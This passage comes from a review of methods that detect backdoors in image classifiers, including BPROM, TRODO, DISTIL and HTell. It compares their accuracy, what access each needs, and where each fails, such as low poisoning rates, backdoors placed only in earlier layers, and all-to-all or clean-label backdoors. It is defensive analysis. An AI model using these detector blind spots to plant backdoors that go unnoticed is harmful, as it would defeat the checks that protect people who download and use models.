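4. The inspector finds a border for the suspect model by trial and error, since its weights are hidden, and passes its probabilities to the forest.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 30 clean and 30 backdoored models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. BPROM's AUROC was 1.000 for all eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and averaged 0.983 on GTSRB, although the reference models contained only one simple type of backdoor. The best competitor, which judges individual images rather than whole models, averaged 0.963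 and 0.950, respectively.

Trigger size did not affect how well BPROM detected backdoors, but the poisoning rate did. For the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 1.000 when 20% of the training data was poisoned, 0.933 at 10% and 0.607 at 5%. The backdoor worked at least 99% of the time at all three rates, including 5%, where BPROM did not do much better than chance.

This decline makes sense because less poisoning also did less damage to the new task. But it conflicts with the main comparison, where BPROM scored 1.000 even though the same type of attack poisoned only 0.3% of the data. In another test, BPROM scored 1 against a patch trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. Huang and colleagues call the changes minor fluctuations and don't explain the conflict.

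The choice of outside task can matter too. With photographs of house numbers in place of STL-10, the average AUROC stayed at 0.995 for CIFAR-10 models but was 0.900 for GTSRB models. On GTSRB, the AUROC for WaNet, the warping trigger, fell from 0.933 to 0.500. The F1 score in that test was 0.667, which is what a detector gets by labelling every model backdoored when half of them are. Yet BPROM scored 1.000 on both measures against several other triggers in the same series. A single forest classifying the same clean models could hardly produce both results, so something besides the trigger probably changed between the tests.

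Huang and colleagues also evaluated larger datasets, but their text and tables disagree. For ImageNet, the average AUROC is 0.9996 in the text and 0.957 in the table. They acknowledge that BPROM performs poorly on *all-to-all* backdoors, which map each class to a different one instead of mapping every class to a single target.

Preparing an inspection for ResNet18 took 4.8 hours of training with 20 reference models. Using only two reference models lowered the AUROC for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10 to 0.667.

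### Nudging unfamiliar images

An inspector who has the model's weights can search more directly for signs of a backdoor. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, describe a method called TRODO, which they first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They argue that backdoor training leaves *blind spots*, regions where the model mistakes OOD images for familiar ones. TRODO changes the pixels of OOD images slightly, in whatever direction makes the model more confident, and measures how much its confidence rises:

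$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,p_{\max}(x_i^{*}) - p_{\max}(x_i)\,\bigr], \qquad \lVert x_i^{*} - x_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

Here x_i is an OOD image, x_i* is the same image after the nudge, and p_max is the highest probability the model gives any class for that image. The limit ε keeps the nudges small. The inspector sets it to the smallest value at which nudging raises the average confidence of a clean reference model of the same design to 0.5. The inspector also uses the reference model's scores to set the alarm threshold.

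Suppose a nudge raises the clean reference model's confidence from 0.15 to 0.50, a score of 0.35. If a nudge of the same size raises the suspect model's confidence from 0.15 to 0.85, its score is 0.70, and the inspector would have good reason to suspect a backdoor.

This test works best if the model starts with low confidence on OOD images, as Mirzaei and colleagues assume. But classifiers often assign unfamiliar images to the same class with high confidence. If a model's confidence starts at 0.80, it can rise by at most 0.20, so a backdoored model with a strong bias toward one class could get a low score and pass.

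For linear networks and a simplified two-layer network, Mirzaei and colleagues prove that a model's sensitivity to nudges grows at least in proportion to the share of triggered training examples multiplied by the size of the trigger. In practice, the share made little difference to TRODO's accuracy, which was 88.8% with 1% of the data poisoned and 90.7% with 10%.

### How well TRODO worked, and on which images

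Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on five image datasets, each with 160 clean and 160 backdoored models, so guessing would be right half the time. When TRODO had a few clean images from the main task, which it distorts until they no longer show a recognisable class, it judged 90.7% of the models correctly. When it had none, it used distorted images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of varied photographs, and judged 79.4% correctly. TRODO also worked on the all-to-all backdoors that BPROM struggles with, with an accuracy of 87.5% with clean main-task images and 79.2% without them.

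The source of the OOD images had a large effect. The table shows accuracy for three kinds of model.

| OOD images | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale clothing | 94.6% | 78.7% | 80.4% |
| House numbers | 92.3% | 82.6% | 84.3% |
| STL-10 | 70.9% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.2% | 91.0% | 96.6% |

Images that resemble those in the main task generally work better, as they did for BackdoorIndicator. STL-10 is the best choice for CIFAR-10 models and the worst for digit models. An inspector therefore has to know roughly what kind of images the model was made for, even if they don't need its training data.

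The results also depend on the confidence level that sets the size of the nudge. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.0% at the default of 0.5 to 81.0% at 0.6. The default gave the best result on four of the five datasets, so the main reported accuracy comes from a favourable setting.

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested TRODO on TrojAI, a public benchmark from a US intelligence research agency. The benchmark gets harder from round to round, and TRODO's accuracy was 86.2% in the first round they tested and 61.3% in the last. K-Arm, an older method, was more accurate than TRODO in three of the six rounds, although they write that TRODO beats earlier scanners by a large margin.

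### Later tests of the 2024 methods

TRODO lost its lead when *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a new method by the same lead author. The new method, also called DISTIL, uses an image generator to reconstruct a possible trigger, then measures how strongly that pattern changes the model's predictions on other images. The averages below cover 11 attacks on each dataset and are calculated from the individual results.

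| Dataset | TRODO | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.0% | 90.4% |
| GTSRB | 78.6% | 88.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 76.1% | 86.2% |

DISTIL was more accurate in 30 of the 33 comparisons. TRODO also did worse than in its original tests, where it reached 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on GTSRB. The new attacks in the later tests can't fully explain this drop, because TRODO's accuracy against WaNet on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 100% in the original paper to 80.0% in the later one.

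On models that locate objects in an image, TRODO was barely better than guessing, with 52.0% accuracy, while DISTIL reached 63.7%. ODSCAN, a scanner designed for such models, can apparently do much better. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives its average accuracy as 94%, though on a different test.

BPROM's near-perfect scores also date from 2024 and are difficult to compare with newer results. MM-BD, a detector included in several of these papers, illustrates the problem. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.838 for it, and the original TRODO paper reports an accuracy of 77.3%. In a 2026 test, it caught only 31.9% of backdoored models and flagged 26.0% of clean ones. That test used a stricter standard, counting a detection only if the method also named the right target class, but the choice of models probably matters as well.

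### Sending random features to the head

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HTell, which searches for a backdoor without using images. It skips most of the network and sends random feature vectors straight to the *head*, the last part, which turns features into class scores.

The reasoning starts from what a backdoor has to achieve there. Suppose a trigger shifts an image's features from z to z + δ. For the target class t to win against every other class j by a margin Δ, the head's weights w and constants b must satisfy

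$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot z + (w_t - w_j)\cdot \delta + (b_t - b_j) > \Delta$$

When an image comes from another class and j is its true class, the first term is negative, so the other two have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by making w_t longer or b_t larger, among other ways. These changes can also enlarge the target class's region, so random features fall in it more often.

HTell sends N random vectors h_n through the head and averages the probability of each class:

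$$r_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_c(h_n)$$

If the largest class average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and names that class as the target. A perfectly balanced head with ten classes would give each class an average of 0.1, and the threshold in one ten-class test was 0.179. For some network designs, HTell uses a similar measure that gives more weight to high probabilities.

Yu and colleagues tested HTell on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models across four datasets. It detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged nine of the clean ones (2.11%). Each check took 12.69 milliseconds on average. If one in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, about a third of HTell's flags would be correct, and an inspector could then examine the flagged models with a slower method.

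### Where head probing fails

HTell needs no images from any real task to inspect a model, but setting it up requires many other models. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the threshold and the type of random vector for each network design. A new design requires new reference models, and a poor choice makes detection much less accurate. The table shows TPR and FPR for the two types of random vector.

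| Network | Gaussian values around 0 | Uniform values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 96.8% / 0.0% | 62.5% / 10.0% |
| PreactResNet18 | 98.1% / 1.1% | 57.1% / 9.1% |
| VGG16 | 75.0% / 12.5% | 98.7% / 0.0% |
| ResNet18 | 81.3% / 8.2% | 99.1% / 1.1% |

The right choice depends mainly on whether a network's features can be negative. The features that reach the head of a ResNet18 can't be negative, but about half of all Gaussian values are, and this head never receives such values in normal use.

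A more serious weakness is that HTell depends on the backdoor having changed the head. When the backdoor was entirely in the earlier layers, HTell caught only 10.7% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 5.0% of backdoored GTSRB models. Feeding in the random vectors one block earlier raised these rates to 92.1% and 89.3%, but an inspector wouldn't know in advance where to feed them in.

HTell's usual rule also doesn't suit all-to-all backdoors, which have no single target class, or *clean-label* backdoors, whose poisoned training images keep their correct labels. For these, Yu and colleagues compare the model's averages for all classes with those of clean reference models. This variant caught 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors and 86 of 88 clean-label ones, but it can't identify a target class. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean models in the all-to-all test and 10% in the clean-label test.

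### What each method needs

| | BPROM | TRODO | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect model | Queries that return probabilities | Weights, to compute the nudges | Ability to run the head separately |
| Images | Clean main-task images and an outside task | OOD images; clean main-task images help | None from a real task |
| Reference models | About 20, half with a backdoor | One clean model per network design | 570 in the main tests, most with a backdoor |
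| Time | Hours of preparation, then a search for each suspect's border | About 2 to 16 minutes per TrojAI model | About 13 milliseconds per model after calibration |

Only BPROM can inspect a model behind an ordinary web service. HTell doesn't need to read the weights, but it does need access to the head, which a service that accepts only images doesn't provide.

BackdoorIndicator's images are fixed, so it can miss a backdoor because of feature mismatch. The three methods for finished models are less prone to this. TRODO moves its images towards a blind spot, so they don't have to start inside one, but they must start fairly close because TRODO can only change them by a limited amount. HTell spreads its random vectors widely, but they have to cover the range of features that the head normally receives. BPROM doesn't need its outside images to resemble triggered ones, because it looks for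 a distortion that affects many classes. The WaNet result with house numbers suggests that some outside tasks still fail to reveal the distortion.

HTell is fast enough for a federated server, which could check ten clients' models in about an eighth of a second. Uneven data would be a bigger obstacle than speed, because it could enlarge one class's region in the head of an honest client's model. Yu and colleagues tested fully trained models, not client updates, so the false positive rate of 2.11% may not hold for clients with uneven data.
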